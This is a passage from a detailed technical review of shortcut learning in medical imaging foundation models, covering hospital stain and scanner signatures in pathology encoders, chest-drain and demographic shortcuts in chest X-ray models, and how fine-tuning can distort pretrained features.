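*Building the world's first truly global medical foundation model* (Tham, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to pretrain RETFound's successor, Global RETFound, on more than 100 million retinal photographs from over 100 countries. The project had partners in more than 65 countries at the time, and Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Quest to build the first medical AI foundation model* gives the same figure for the number of countries the images come from. Some of the photographs will be synthetic, because hospitals that can't share patient images may instead train an image generator locally and share its weights.

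The consortium's project doesn't yet provide evidence that diversity improves robustness, because it still plans to test the model on real photographs from datasets that it hasn't used for pretraining. To separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity, it would also need a second model pretrained on the same number of photographs from only a few countries.

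## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Juodelyte and colleagues had to add shortcuts to their data artificially, but in pathology each laboratory leaves its own cue on the slides it prepares. Every pathology foundation model tested so far encodes this cue in its features, though the best recent models give it less weight. The cue does the most harm when the hospital also predicts the diagnosis in the training data.

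### How a laboratory marks its slides

A laboratory fixes a tissue sample in chemicals, cuts it into thin sections, then stains and scans them. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin, colours cell nuclei purple and most other tissue pink, but the exact shades depend on the laboratory's protocol. The scanner's optics, resolution and image compression also affect the image. Software then cuts the scan into small patches for the encoder, and every patch shows the effects of the staining and scanning.

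Self-supervised pretraining does not inherently push a model to discard hospital signatures. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that it rewards features that capture recurring structure, whether biological or technical. Most recent pathology encoders use methods from the DINO family, which train a model to match two views of a patch, and a shared stain and scanner can help it do so. The image alterations in these methods were originally designed for everyday photographs, so they may not hide these cues.

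Patients also differ between hospitals, so a site signature could be partly biological. The PLISM dataset removes this possibility by using the same tissue samples throughout, stained with 13 protocols and scanned on seven machines. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested whether seven encoders could match a patch to the same spot, processed differently, among 256 candidates. They succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner changed, and in 56% to 83% when only the stain changed. The stain test was harder partly because it used neighbouring sections of tissue, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

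A pathology model's features can depend more on the scanner than on the hospital. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) plotted the features that one encoder, Phikon-v2, extracted from slides from five Dutch hospitals. The three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, and the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters.

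### A benchmark that separates tissue from hospital

In most collections of slides, the hospital a slide comes from is correlated with the disease it shows. In The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, each source code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. An encoder that only separated the sources would therefore also seem to separate the cancers.

PathoROB, a public benchmark, avoids this problem. Researchers in Germany and the Netherlands introduced it in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), published in Nature Communications, and tested 20 foundation models. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, it has about 100,000 patches covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They form four datasets:

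- Camelyon, with lymph node tissue that does or doesn't contain breast cancer;
- TCGA 2×2, with 94 combinations of two classes and two centres;
- TCGA 4×4, with four classes and four centres;
- Tolkach ESCA, with tissue from patients with oesophageal cancer.

The researchers selected patches so that each hospital has the same mix of tissue classes. Knowing the hospital therefore doesn't help in guessing the class, and an encoder that groups patches by hospital gets no credit for grouping them by tissue, or vice versa.

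### The robustness index

PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, is computed from each patch's nearest neighbours in feature space, excluding patches from the same slide. Suppose a tumour patch from Utrecht has the following seven nearest neighbours.

| Neighbours | Tissue | Hospital | Use in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tumour | Utrecht | Ignored |
| 2 | Tumour | Nijmegen | Same class, other centre (SO) |
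| 1 | Normal | Utrecht | Other class, same centre (OS) |
| 1 | Normal | Nijmegen | Ignored |

The three tumour patches from Utrecht share both tissue type and hospital with the first patch, and the normal patch from Nijmegen shares neither, so these four can't show which property matters more. Each of the other three neighbours shares only one property. Two share the tissue type and one shares the hospital, so the score for this patch would be 2/3, or 0.67.

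The index adds up the counts for all patches before dividing:

robustness index = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS).

If a second patch had no SO neighbours and four OS neighbours, the index for the two patches together would be 2/7, or 0.29. The index is 1 if every informative neighbour shares the tissue class, 0 if every one shares the hospital, and 0.5 if the two kinds are equally common. In a balanced dataset, features arranged at random would also score 0.5 if there were as many centres as classes, but they would score higher if there were more centres than classes, so scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable.

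The number of neighbours also affects the score. PathoROB first finds the number at which each encoder's neighbours best predict the tissue class, then uses the median of these numbers for every encoder. Grisi and colleagues, who are not part of the PathoROB team, reran this procedure on 20 encoders and got a median of 11 neighbours on Camelyon. With so few neighbours, only 10% to 46% of patches had any informative neighbour, depending on the encoder. The other patches had no effect on the score, so the encoders' scores were based on different sets of patches.

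Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin that covers every patch. It finds the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind, however far away they are, and compares their average distances, d:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A positive margin means that patches with the same tissue from other hospitals are closer. The two measures rank encoders almost identically (rank correlation 0.95 on Camelyon), so the missing patches don't seem to distort the overall order much. But the margin also shows for how many patches the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue. This share was 13% even for Virchow2, which tied for the best median margin on Camelyon, and 99% for Hibou-L.

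### Scores of current encoders

The 20 models in the PathoROB study scored between 0.463 and 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which cites an earlier version of the study. The next table gives scores that Filiot and colleagues measured with PathoROB's official code.

| Encoder | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
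| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.703 | 0.812 | 0.918 | 0.811 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.622 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |

The encoders differ most on Camelyon. Phikon-v2's score of 0.019 means that of every 1,000 informative neighbours, 981 came from the same hospital but showed the wrong tissue. Yet in Grisi and colleagues' rerun, a vote among its nearest neighbours still distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 95% balanced accuracy. Most of those neighbours share both the tissue and the hospital, so the vote is usually right as long as the hospital has supplied labelled examples of both tissue types. This kind of test can't measure how well Phikon-v2 would do at a hospital that has supplied no labelled examples.

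Simple classifiers can easily identify the source hospital from every encoder's features. BIFOLD reports that linear probes identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy across the 20 models. In Grisi and colleagues' rerun on Camelyon, a nearest-neighbour classifier did so with 91% to nearly 100% balanced accuracy. The more accurately this classifier identified the hospital, the lower the encoder's robustness index (rank correlation −0.95).

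Scores from the first version of the index aren't comparable with these scores. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, divided the number of neighbours from the same class by the number from the same centre. Neighbours that share both class and centre count towards each number, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the other nine models scored below 1.

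### Size and pretraining data

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data did best in the PathoROB study, as did models trained on images with text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives a correlation of 0.692 between the index and the amount of training data. This fits the idea that exposure to more laboratories helps, but developers who collect more slides also tend to use bigger networks and newer methods.

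There are clear exceptions. Prov-GigaPath has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 171,000 slides, but it scored lower than Midnight-12k, which was trained only on TCGA. That training may have raised Midnight-12k's score on TCGA, but Midnight-12k also scored higher than Prov-GigaPath on Camelyon, where overlap between training and test data is an unlikely explanation.

An earlier study by some of the PathoROB researchers, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), seemed to find the opposite trend. It reported that newer encoders, trained on more data, generally carried stronger site signatures. The two findings are compatible because a linear probe can detect hospital information anywhere in the features, whereas the index measures whether the hospital determines which patches have similar features. On Camelyon slides, linear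 probes identified the hospital almost perfectly from Virchow's features, but distance-based methods recovered less site information from Virchow than from UNI, Prov-GigaPath or Phikon.

Grisi and colleagues also tested a version of DINOv2 pretrained only on everyday photographs. It scored 0.561 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, though it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumour. Pretraining on pathology slides therefore seems to have improved accuracy in every case, but often increased the hospital's influence relative to the tissue's. This comparison covers one general encoder on one dataset, and the index covered 68% of its patches, far more than for any pathology encoder. However, 11 pathology encoders also scored below DINOv2 on the margin.

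### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Kömen and colleagues tested whether a site signature misleads a classifier by making the hospital a useful clue to the label during training but a misleading one during testing. They froze each encoder and trained linear probes to tell tumour from normal patches in lymph node slides from hospitals in Nijmegen and Utrecht. The table shows the number of patches in each set.

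| Set | Nijmegen, normal | Nijmegen, tumour | Utrecht, normal | Utrecht, tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, balanced | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Training, mild bias | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Training, strong bias | 2,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| Training, complete bias | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Test, always | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training. It was much lower with strong bias, and with complete bias it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The probes had learned to treat the Nijmegen signature as a sign of tumour, so they classified healthy tissue from Nijmegen as cancerous and tumours from Utrecht as normal.

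Under both mild and strong bias, newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow lost somewhat less accuracy than older ones. The test was small, with each training set drawn from 12 slides and the test set from four. It was also a worst case, because the relation between hospital and diagnosis rarely reverses completely in practice. Milder versions are common, for example when a cancer centre supplies most of the tumours in a dataset and a general hospital supplies most of the healthy tissue.

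PathoROB includes a more gradual test, which Grisi and colleagues ran on their 20 encoders. They increased the correlation V between centre and diagnosis in the training data from 0 to 1 and measured the probe's performance A(V) at each step. Their summary of the loss is

∫₀¹ [A(V) − A(0)] / [A(0) − chance] dV,

which is the average change as a share of the performance above guessing that the probe had before any bias. The division keeps weak probes from looking robust. On prostate biopsies from unfamiliar sources, for example, Prov-GigaPath started at a balanced accuracy of 0.548. It lost only 1.2% by PathoROB's own measure but 10.7% by this one.

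Encoders with a higher robustness index also tended to lose less performance. On patches from the training centres, the index's rank correlation across three datasets was 0.86 to 0.92 with the loss measure and 0.88 to 0.93 with the margin. On patches from centres that supplied no training data, its correlation with the margin was weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, because those results also depend on how well the probe generalises to a new laboratory.

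Whole-slide encoders, which combine a slide's patches into one set of features, have the same weakness. On prostate biopsies from the two hospitals used in training, the average loss ranged from 6.5% for MOOZY to 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath.

### Corrections without retraining

A hospital that uses a frozen encoder can correct the image before encoding it or the features afterwards. Stain normalisation corrects the image by shifting the colours of each patch towards a common reference. Kömen and colleagues tried two standard methods, Reinhard and Macenko. After normalisation, linear probes still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy on the lymph node slides and over 80% on lung cancer slides for most encoders. Normalisation improved tumour detection when the training data were biased, but when the bias was complete, accuracy stayed below 50%.

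Batch correction uses statistics from each centre to align the features. According to BIFOLD, PathoROB's developers found that such corrections substantially reduce errors caused by the hospital but don't eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that combining stain normalisation with batch correction still left some loss in performance across centres.

The hospital signature is hard to remove partly because it is spread across many features. Kömen and colleagues reduced the features to principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and found site information in many of them. For UNI and Phikon, the hospital could be predicted from the first ten components almost as accurately as from the full set.

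Batch correction is also less reliable when hospitals see different patients. If one hospital has more tumours, its average features differ partly for that reason, and forcing the averages to match removes some of the difference between tumour and normal tissue. If each class in the labelled data comes from a different hospital, no correction based on those data alone can separate hospital differences from tissue differences. A new hospital may need to supply enough slides to estimate its statistics before the correction works there.

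Kömen and colleagues recommend balancing the labelled data, which avoids these problems when each hospital has enough cases of each kind. Another option is to fine-tune the encoder to ignore stain and scanner, which raised the index of every model Filiot and colleagues tried.

### Can a signature be harmless?

Site information in the features need not affect a diagnosis. A linear probe can assign it zero weight, and the probes that Kömen and colleagues trained on balanced data performed well even though the hospital could be predicted almost perfectly from the features. Similarly, Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did only slightly worse in Indiana when its training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, and the best mammography encoders also separated Vietnamese from American images. Accurate prediction of the hospital from a model's features is therefore not enough to show that the model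 is unsafe.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* supports this view more directly. It tested seven models on soft tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner, and found encouraging robustness in UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

But the biased-training experiments show that probes use the hospital signature when it helps them fit the labels, and Grisi and colleagues found that the harm correlates with how strongly the signature shapes the features. Accuracy on tumours doesn't explain why some models are more robust than others. CONCH and Hibou-L both recognised tumour tissue with 97% balanced accuracy on Camelyon, but their robustness indices were 0.662 and 0.013.

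Hospital signatures can also cause errors in some uses even when the labels are unbiased. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by the cancer type of their nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that caused breast and colon cancer to be confused. Both cancers came from the same five centres, so about 20% of those neighbours should have shared the patch's centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. Searching an archive for similar cases also relies on finding nearest neighbours, and *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) warns that such a search can return slides with similar staining instead of similar disease.

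The signature can also shift a model's risk estimates without changing how it ranks patients. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study that scanned the same slides on different scanners. Calibration changed with the scanner even where AUROC stayed largely stable, and neither larger models nor more pretraining data reliably prevented this.

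### Atlas 2 and other recent models

Atlas 2 has the highest published scores for a model without such extra fine-tuning. The Berlin company Aignostics developed it with the Mayo Clinic and two German university hospitals. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 2 billion parameters, pretrained on 5.5 million slides from the three hospitals. The encoder's robustness index was 0.940 on Camelyon, 0.879 on TCGA and 0.964 on Tolkach ESCA, an average of 0.928. In the same comparison, its predecessor, Atlas, scored 0.785 on Camelyon and Virchow2 scored 0.799.

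Atlas 2 also had the highest average accuracy on the tissue and molecular prediction tasks in that comparison, so its robustness doesn't seem to have reduced its accuracy. But it differs from Atlas in data volume, network size and training method, and the scores can't show which of these explains the difference between the two models. Three hospitals is also a small number for a collection of that size, although the slides include many stains and scanners.

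The developers measured these scores themselves, using PathoROB's public code and default settings. However, five of them, including Alber, also co-wrote the PathoROB study, and no outside group is known to have repeated the measurement. A newer ranking of 25 pathology encoders comes with *croma*, the software that Grisi and colleagues released with their margin. Atlas 2 is not in the top eight, probably because the ranking doesn't cover it.

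Outside groups have measured other recent models. Grisi and colleagues measured an index of 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM on Camelyon, close to the 0.862 that Filiot and colleagues found and well above the 0.375 for the older Prov-GigaPath. Features have therefore improved in at least some new encoders. However, the index doesn't show whether this makes a diagnosis more reliable at a new hospital, because it compares distances between patches, not a classifier's internal and external accuracy.

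## Shortcuts in chest X-ray foundation models

The best-studied shortcut in chest X-rays is the chest drain, or chest tube, which many patients with a pneumothorax already have as treatment. A classifier that relies on drains will do best on these patients, who need it least because they are already being treated.

Supervised networks have long had this weakness. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained a DenseNet-121 on 24,000 Stanford X-rays. Each test set contained 300 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. AUROC was 0.847 on Stanford data and 0.811 on NIH data when every pneumothorax image included a drain, but only 0.767 and 0.655 when none did.

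At the new hospital, the network lost less than 4 points on treated patients and 11 on untreated ones. An external test set with many patients who have drains can therefore hide most of a model's drop in performance. The size of the difference between treated and untreated patients is uncertain, because different people labelled the drains in the two datasets and the NIH scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points between training runs.

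### Eight encoders with and without a tube

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, looked for the same weakness in eight pretrained encoders. They used 4,758 X-rays from one public dataset, half of which showed a pneumothorax. They also trained SegFormer, a transformer, from scratch as a supervised baseline. The table gives each model's sensitivity for the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, with all the pretrained encoders frozen and fitted with linear probes.

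| Model | Pretraining | With a tube | Without a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | Medical images with text | 0.967 | 0.500 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical images with text | 0.956 | 0.500 |
| Ark+ | Chest X-rays with diagnostic labels | 0.939 | 0.483 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays alone | 0.935 | 0.517 |
| CheXagent | Chest X-rays with text | 0.933 | 0.520 |
| SigLIP2 | General images with text | 0.867 | 0.440 |
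| DINOv2 | General images alone | 0.838 | 0.583 |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from biomedical articles | 0.837 | 0.500 |
| SegFormer | None | 0.911 | 0.464 |

Li and colleagues label these scores AUROC in a supplementary table but sensitivity elsewhere. The scores must be sensitivities, because those for the 138 cases without a tube correspond to whole numbers of cases when split into five test folds. Each fold had only about 28 of these cases, so the estimates are rough. RAD-DINO's interval for cases without a tube runs from 0.250 to 0.600.

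Every model missed far more of the small pneumothoraces when the patient had no chest tube. Most of the medical encoders beat DINOv2 on patients with tubes, but none did on patients without them. SegFormer's gap between the two groups was about as large as those of the best medical encoders, so a network doesn't need large-scale pretraining to learn the shortcut.

Full fine-tuning raised sensitivity on X-rays without a tube to 0.720 for MedImageInsight and 0.586 for Ark+, and hardly changed either model's sensitivity on X-rays with a tube. RAD-DINO's sensitivity on X-rays without a tube fell to 0.379, but that change wasn't significant.

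### How prevalence widens the gap

In this dataset, 87% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 23% of those without. Ranking patients only by whether they had a tube would give an AUROC of 0.81. The eight encoders scored between 0.870 and 0.964 with linear probes.

Sensitivity doesn't itself depend on prevalence, but a classifier that has learned these rates will give the same lungs a different score when a tube is present. By Bayes' rule,

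log-odds of pneumothorax = log-odds in the patient's group + evidence from the lungs.

The first term is 1.89 with a tube and −1.22 without one. Suppose the classifier's evidence from the lungs has an AUROC of 0.86 in both groups and follows normal distributions with equal spread. If the classifier flags every patient whose risk is above 50%, its sensitivity will be 98% with a tube and 49% without one, and its false-positive rates will be 68% and 6%.

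Different prevalence could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Li and colleagues found, even if the models recognised pneumothorax equally well in both groups. The classifier would still have to use the tube, or something correlated with it, so the models may well be using a shortcut. However, Li and colleagues describe the results without a tube as no better than random guessing, when sensitivity has no fixed chance level and they don't give false-positive rates by tube status. A lower threshold for patients without tubes might recover many of the missed cases.

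A second experiment counts against another possible explanation, that pneumothoraces with a tube are easier to see. Li and colleagues trained the same models to outline the pneumothorax, and small pneumothoraces were no easier to outline when a tube was present. SegFormer's Dice score was 0.248 with a tube and 0.308 without.

Frozen encoders may also discard information about small findings. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added tiny marks and blurs to X-rays and trained linear probes to detect them. Probes on the whole-image features that classifiers normally use did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.500 to 0.524. Probes on features from the altered region were almost perfect, although selecting those features required knowing where the alteration was. The study didn't test pneumothorax,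 but a small one could be lost from the whole-image features in the same way, leaving a large tube as the main evidence.

The harm depends on how many patients already have tubes. In Li and colleagues' data, 77% of the small pneumothoraces had one, which gives RAD-DINO's probe an overall sensitivity of about 84% for these cases. In an emergency department where no patient has a tube yet, sensitivity would be about 52%, even with the same scanner.

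### Drains in zero-shot classification

A linear probe is trained on labelled images, so the probe itself could have learned to link tubes to pneumothorax. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, avoided this by testing six vision-language models without fitting a classifier to labels. The models included CheXzero, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight and MedCLIP.

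On NIH X-rays, five of the six models detected pneumothorax better in images with chest drains than in images without them. Their area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that guessing scores 0 at any prevalence, was 0.09 to 0.30 higher in images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, detected pneumothorax no better than guessing on X-rays from Boston.

Radiology reports often mention a pneumothorax and its drain together, so these models could have learned the link from the reports. But Sourget and colleagues didn't match the groups by the size of the pneumothorax, and larger ones are both easier to see and more likely to need a drain.

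### Probes inside MedCLIP

MedCLIP learns to match X-rays with text by comparing the medical concepts in each. Its image encoder is a ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) froze the encoder and trained 17 linear probes to detect a disease, one on each block and one on the final output. They then compared the probes' confidence between groups of patients, measuring confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

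| Disease and dataset | Possible shortcut | Change in confidence | Final AUROC by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, NIH | Chest drain | Groups separate from block 13 | 0.840 with a drain, 0.812 without |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | Scanner manufacturer | Rises at blocks 4–6 and 13, similar in both groups | 0.917 Imaging Dynamics, 0.893 Philips |
| Pneumothorax, PadChest | Scanner manufacturer | Rises at block 3 | 0.852 Imaging Dynamics, 0.801 Philips |

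Earlier research with artificial shortcuts found that networks pick up diffuse noise in early layers and distinct objects in later ones. The drain result fits this pattern. Among patients without a pneumothorax, the later probes were also more confident when a drain was present, but this measure doesn't show whether their predictions moved towards or away from pneumothorax.

The scanner result for pneumothorax is very uncertain because only four of the positive test images came from Imaging Dynamics machines. Those machines also print an "R" on the image, so the cue could be the letter instead of the scanner's noise. The PadChest curves for men and women did not clearly differ.

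Pedersen and colleagues compared different patients and didn't add or remove a drain, so they can't tell whether the drain changed any prediction. The gap of only 3 AUROC points isn't reassuring, because they calculated AUROC separately for images labelled as having a drain and for the others. A classifier that raised its score by the same amount for every drain would rank patients within each group exactly as before, so neither AUROC would change. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' design does expose such a classifier, because they used drain-free healthy images in both tests.

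The drain labels are also unreliable. Both Pedersen and Sourget used a network to label drains in NIH patients without pneumothorax. By these labels, 46% of these patients' test images contain a drain, compared with 11% in Li and colleagues' data. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images by eye, and three that were labelled drain-free showed a drain.

### Sex, race and age

A classifier can also use a patient's sex, race or age as a cue. If its accuracy differs between demographic groups, its overall accuracy will change at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

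*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this on CXR-Foundation, which Google had pretrained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States, labelled normal or abnormal. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on the model's frozen features with Stanford labels, and compared them with a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained further on the same Stanford images.

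The researchers first reduced each model's features to the three directions of greatest variation, which mainly captured disease. Along each direction, they then compared men with women, and three racial groups with one another. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference for the foundation model, compared with four for DenseNet.

To compare accuracy, Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that age, race and disease rates were balanced. They set each model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20% and calculated Youden's index. Relative to the average across groups, the foundation model's index for identifying X-rays with no finding was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and its index for detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. DenseNet had smaller gaps between groups and was more accurate overall.

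The foundation model therefore did not protect against these biases, but its pretraining may not have caused the larger gaps. Google offered only the model's features, not its weights, so Glocker and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it as they had DenseNet. Freezing the encoder could explain part of those gaps.

Later work found bias in vision-language models too. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports that one such model's rate of missed disease varied more across patient groups than radiologists' did. Naming the patient's sex or other details in the prompt reduced this disparity for lung opacity but not for pneumonia.

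Sourget and colleagues found clear gaps between age groups in Boston, but smaller ones between the sexes and most racial groups. Small neural networks could still identify sex (AUROC 0.86 to 0.97) and race (0.67 to 0.80) from all six models' features. As with hospital signatures in pathology, this doesn't prove that a disease classifier uses the information. Without a conventional network for comparison, it's unclear from the gaps whether pretraining increased or reduced bias.

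Bias can also enter through the prompt. In *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models received a few example X-rays with diagnoses before each new case. The models learned from these examples how common pneumothorax was in each demographic group. Their performance differed between groups even after the researchers controlled for those rates.

### Editing one thing in the image

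Researchers can directly test whether a cue changes a model's prediction by editing the cue in one patient's X-ray and running the model on both versions. Comparing patients with and without the cue cannot show whether the cue itself changed the prediction.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built *RoentMod*, a tool that adds a finding to a real X-ray based on a written instruction. They tested two supervised DenseNets from TorchXRayVision and two foundation models, Google's ELIXR-B and Ark+. Starting from X-rays with no reported finding, they added one of six conditions, such as fluid or a lung mass, and measured how the models' scores for the other five changed.

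All four models raised their scores for conditions that Cooke and colleagues hadn't asked the tool to add. Ark+, a foundation model, was less affected overall than ELIXR-B and both supervised networks, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition. ELIXR-B, also a foundation model, was strongly affected, especially in its scores for pneumonia and oedema.

Some of these increases may have been correct. Radiologists saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of the edited images for the six conditions, but they also saw an enlarged heart in at least 35% of the images meant to show something else. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that medical editing tests have lacked matching control edits on the same image. A model could react to traces of editing instead of the new finding.

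Cooke and colleagues didn't test drains or pneumothorax, but researchers could do so with other tools. *RadEdit* (2023) describes an editor that uses outlines of the pneumothorax and the drain to erase the pneumothorax and leave the drain in place. A less constrained editor removed the drain too, apparently because it had learned to associate the two. An editing tool can therefore have the same shortcut as the classifier it is meant to test.

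### Where the link between drain and disease comes from

RAD-DINO's pretraining seems to have failed to remove the shortcut rather than created it. The model's features represent tubes very well, as its high score for detecting them in New Zealand showed. But it learned from images alone, so the link between tubes and pneumothorax must have come from the probe's labels.

Models can learn the link during pretraining on reports or diagnoses, and a classifier built on their frozen features can then inherit the shortcut. The zero-shot results suggest that several vision-language models learned it before adaptation, although differences in pneumothorax size might explain part of their gap. Glocker and colleagues' results are compatible with the same process for sex and race, but freezing could also explain them. RoentMod can show that an edit changes a prediction, but not whether the model learned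 that response during pretraining or adaptation.

Li and colleagues' dataset could be used to test these explanations for drains. It has 266 X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax, enough to build a set of 1,064 images with 266 for each combination of tube and disease. Researchers could train a probe on part of this set and test it on the rest. If its sensitivity and false-positive rate were similar with and without a tube, the labels would be the likely source of the original gap. If it still gave higher scores to patients with tubes, whether or not they had a pneumothorax, the encoder's features would be the more likely source.

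## Whether fine-tuning at one hospital erodes robustness

Full fine-tuning, unlike a linear probe, changes an encoder's features to fit one hospital's labels. If pretraining made those features robust to differences between scanners and patients, fine-tuning at a hospital with one scanner could undo some of that. In experiments on everyday photographs, fine-tuning does reduce robustness, and the loss ranges from trivial to severe depending on the training settings. The medical evidence is more limited, and in pathology a different kind of fine-tuning improved robustness.

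### How features become distorted

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. A pretrained encoder needs a new head, the final layer that turns features into a score. Developers usually start the head from random weights, so its first predictions are poor. Training reduces the errors by changing the head and the encoder at the same time, which shifts the features of images like the training images more than those of unfamiliar images. The head is fitted to the shifted features, so it works badly on unfamiliar images.

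Kumar and colleagues studied this in a network with two linear layers. An image x is a list of d numbers, the encoder is a matrix B that turns it into k features, and the head v weights those features:

f(x) = vᵀBx.

For a training image whose correct score is y, the squared error is (vᵀBx − y)². Its gradient with respect to the encoder is

2(vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ,

and each training step subtracts a small multiple of this from B. The first factor is the size of the error, so a poor head causes large changes to the encoder. The last factor is the image itself, so B changes only in directions that the training images contain. If a direction u is perpendicular to all of them, then xᵀu = 0 and the feature Bu stays the same however long training lasts.

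For example, suppose an image has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and the correct score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, x₁ + x₂, which is enough to compute the correct score. At the training hospital, x₂ is always zero.

- A linear probe only has to find the right multiplier for the feature. The training cases give v = 2, so the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct at every hospital.
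- Full fine-tuning starts at v = 0 and changes both v and the encoder's weight on x₁. With very small steps, it ends at v ≈ 1.25 and a weight of about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the score is correct at the training hospital. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, so the full score is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

For an external image with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the probe gives the correct score of 4 and the fine-tuned network gives 3.25. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the multiplier on x₂ rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches the correct value of 2. Kumar and colleagues show more generally that, in their model, the network never does as well on external data as the linear probe at any point during fine-tuning.

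### When a probe does better

The result requires the pretrained features to be close already to a set that works at both hospitals, which is plausible if the pretraining images covered both. It also requires the external images to vary in directions that the training images lack. For instance, if each image consists of 10,000 numbers and the training images span only 5,000 directions, external images can vary in the other 5,000.

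Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten shifts between sets of photographs, including satellite images from different regions. They used encoders pretrained with CLIP and with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised contrastive method.

| Method | Internal accuracy | External accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Probe first, then full fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

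Fine-tuning raised internal accuracy by 2 points and lowered external accuracy by 7. External accuracy usually rises with internal accuracy. Where it does, the 2-point gain should have come with a gain in external accuracy, so the loss of effective robustness is more than 7 points.

Fine-tuning could do better than a probe on external data when either condition failed, either because the encoder was weaker (MoCo-v1 instead of MoCo-v2) or because the two datasets were almost alike, as CIFAR-10 and its close copy CIFAR-10.1 are. A hospital therefore can't assume that a frozen encoder is the safer choice. If the frozen features have lost information about small lesions, as in Muthyala and colleagues' experiment, a probe can't recover it.

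The last row of the table shows the remedy that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which first trains a linear probe and then uses it as the starting head for full fine-tuning. The errors are small from the start of fine-tuning, so the gradients that reach the encoder are small too. In the two-property example, fine-tuning would begin at v = 2 with no error, so nothing would change. In the real networks, features moved 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. The extra step adds little computing, since training a probe takes far less than training the whole network.

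### Robustness that appears and then fades

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on large photograph collections, including Google's JFT, and measured their effective robustness after every pass through the labelled data. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on two harder test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random starting weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage.

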